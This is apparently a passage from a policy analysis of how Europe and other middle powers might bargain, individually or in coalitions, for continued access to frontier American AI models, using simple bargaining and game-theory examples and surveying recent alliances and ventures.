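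In a standard bargaining model, each side's share depends on what it could earn without the other. Suppose a machine maker and a laboratory can earn 100 a year together, while the machine maker could earn 60 with an open model and the laboratory could earn 10 elsewhere. Cooperating gains them 30, and if they split that equally, the machine maker gets 75 and the laboratory 25. After five years of integration, leaving would disrupt the factory so much that the machine maker's alternative is worth only 20. The gain from cooperating is now 70, so the machine maker gets 55 and the laboratory 45, although neither has become more productive.

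Leicht replies, in Caffarra's summary, that integration locks in both sides. If the laboratory's alternative in the example falls from 10 to zero, the machine maker's share rises only from 55 to 60, because its own alternative has fallen much further. A laboratory with hundreds of industrial customers can manage without any one of them, so the lock-in would protect a factory only if the laboratory needed the factory's data as much as the factory needed the model.

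One of Caffarra's own claims weakens her argument. She says that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap so much that Europe does not need American models at any price. If so, European companies already have a good alternative, and could sign with a laboratory on good terms as long as they preserved that alternative. They could keep a second model tested and ready, hold their data in formats that another supplier can use, and run the system on computers they control. This would cost money and lose some of the benefit of close integration, but it would answer much of her objection and be cheaper than a European stack.

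Leicht and Caffarra disagree most about the frontier premium. Refusing the American offer will become harmful if the lag grows, as Leicht expects, but Europe can wait if the lag is shrinking, as Caffarra argues. Leicht's case is strongest for cybersecurity, where a lag does the most harm.

### Dependence and the power of companies

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman doubts the whole project, arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November, a summit he found chilling even though it produced no significant agreement. His objection applies particularly to Dada's coalition, because its members rely on the United States for more than AI, and Washington could answer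 a threat over memory chips with one over tariffs or troops.

Dependence is a weaker objection to modest cooperation, because a country that cannot threaten the United States can still test open models with its neighbours or agree with them on a common fallback.

Lindsay Newman, a political-risk analyst, makes a different objection, that companies hold the power these proposals hope to win from states. Segal partly supports this in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He finds that private laboratories increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach, since they have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of the models' weaknesses. Anthropic exercised such power when it selected the members of Project Glasswing and when it decided in November to pause the general release of new models.

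Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, which showed the limits of that power. A middle power therefore needs to persuade both the laboratory and Washington, and either can refuse. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that a planned British taskforce, modelled on the one that bought Covid vaccines, should aim to make continued British access serve the interests of both and to make Britain resilient if it loses access anyway.

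### Why countries bargain alone

Even governments that would gain from a coalition may not join one. Suppose two countries can each refuse to supply the United States until it guarantees access for both. The invented numbers below show one country's benefit minus the harm from American retaliation.

| | The other country holds out | The other country settles with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| It holds out | 3 | −2 |
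| It settles with Washington | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by settling with Washington, whatever the other does. If the other holds out, Washington will offer generous terms to split the pair, so settling brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the other settles, holding out alone invites retaliation. Both therefore settle and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held out. This collective-action problem becomes harder with more members because Washington needs to win over only the most important one or two.

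Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* describes President Trump's approach as "divide and conquer" and argues that bilateral pressure gives Washington more leverage than talks with a cohesive bloc would. It argues that autonomy would require middle powers to give up some freedom to decide for themselves, which they don't want to do. Taiwan, South Korea and the UAE made their own investment deals with the United States, and Pax Silica works in much the same way.

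The 2025 tariff deals with the United States are weaker evidence for bloc bargaining than its supporters might hope. The EU negotiated for 27 countries and accepted a 15% rate on most goods, the same headline rate that Japan and South Korea each got alone. Britain, also alone, got 10%. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because the United States sells Britain more than it buys, which made a deal easier, but the EU's size and unity were not enough to get it a lower rate.

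EU law has solved part of the problem. Member states cannot sign their own tariff deals, so Washington cannot win one over with a separate tariff deal. But they decide on export licences themselves, which is why American officials press the Dutch government about ASML. The EU also has an anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, that allows it to retaliate against a country that uses trade or investment to force a change in European policies. The June cut-off came with no demand on Europe, so the law would probably not have applied.

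Cost can keep a willing country out of a joint programme. Britain and Canada both wanted closer cooperation with the EU. RUSI notes that Canada became the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's defence procurement programme. Britain's talks on joining broke down in November 2025 over how much it should pay.

### What governments and companies have built

A week after the June cut-off, Kaufmann (2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*) reported on new European partnerships, investments and start-ups, but noted that funding and regulation remained obstacles. The main cross-border ventures differ greatly in how much they commit participants to do.

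Canada and Germany agreed on a digital alliance in December 2025 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance at the Munich Security Conference two months later, with a joint declaration of intent on AI. The declaration does not oblige either government to spend money or hire staff, so its value depends on the projects their ministries fund under it.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they had agreed to combine. The companies have several hundred employees between them, and the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, promised Cohere about $600 million. They want to sell AI to governments, banks and others that need control over their data. That sum is about a sixth of what South Korea plans to spend on its second programme, and neither company had a model near the frontier at the time. The merger could give ministries in Ottawa and Berlin a supplier outside American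 ownership, but it will do little for a security team that needs a model as good as Mythos.

The EU's agreements with South Korea and Brazil cover research and data more than models. A 2022 digital partnership with South Korea provides for cooperation on AI, chips and other technologies. In 2025 South Korea also joined part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, so Korean teams can compete for European grants on much the same terms as German or French teams. The programme has its own budget and administrators, but it covers every field of science and does not buy either side a large computer. In January 2026 the EU and Brazil agreed that both sides' privacy laws protect people well enough for personal data to move freely between them. This arrangement needs few staff and no joint budget, and it is useful as soon as companies start to rely on it. A Brazilian hospital, for example,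 can now more easily use a European AI service.

France and Germany have pursued joint action through industry. Fraunhofer, a German network of applied research institutes, worked with the French institutes Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom to coordinate a dialogue among AI executives from both countries (Fraunhofer, 2026). The group's final report, delivered to both governments on 17 April, called for a sovereign and competitive European AI ecosystem. The ministries now have to decide whether to fund one.
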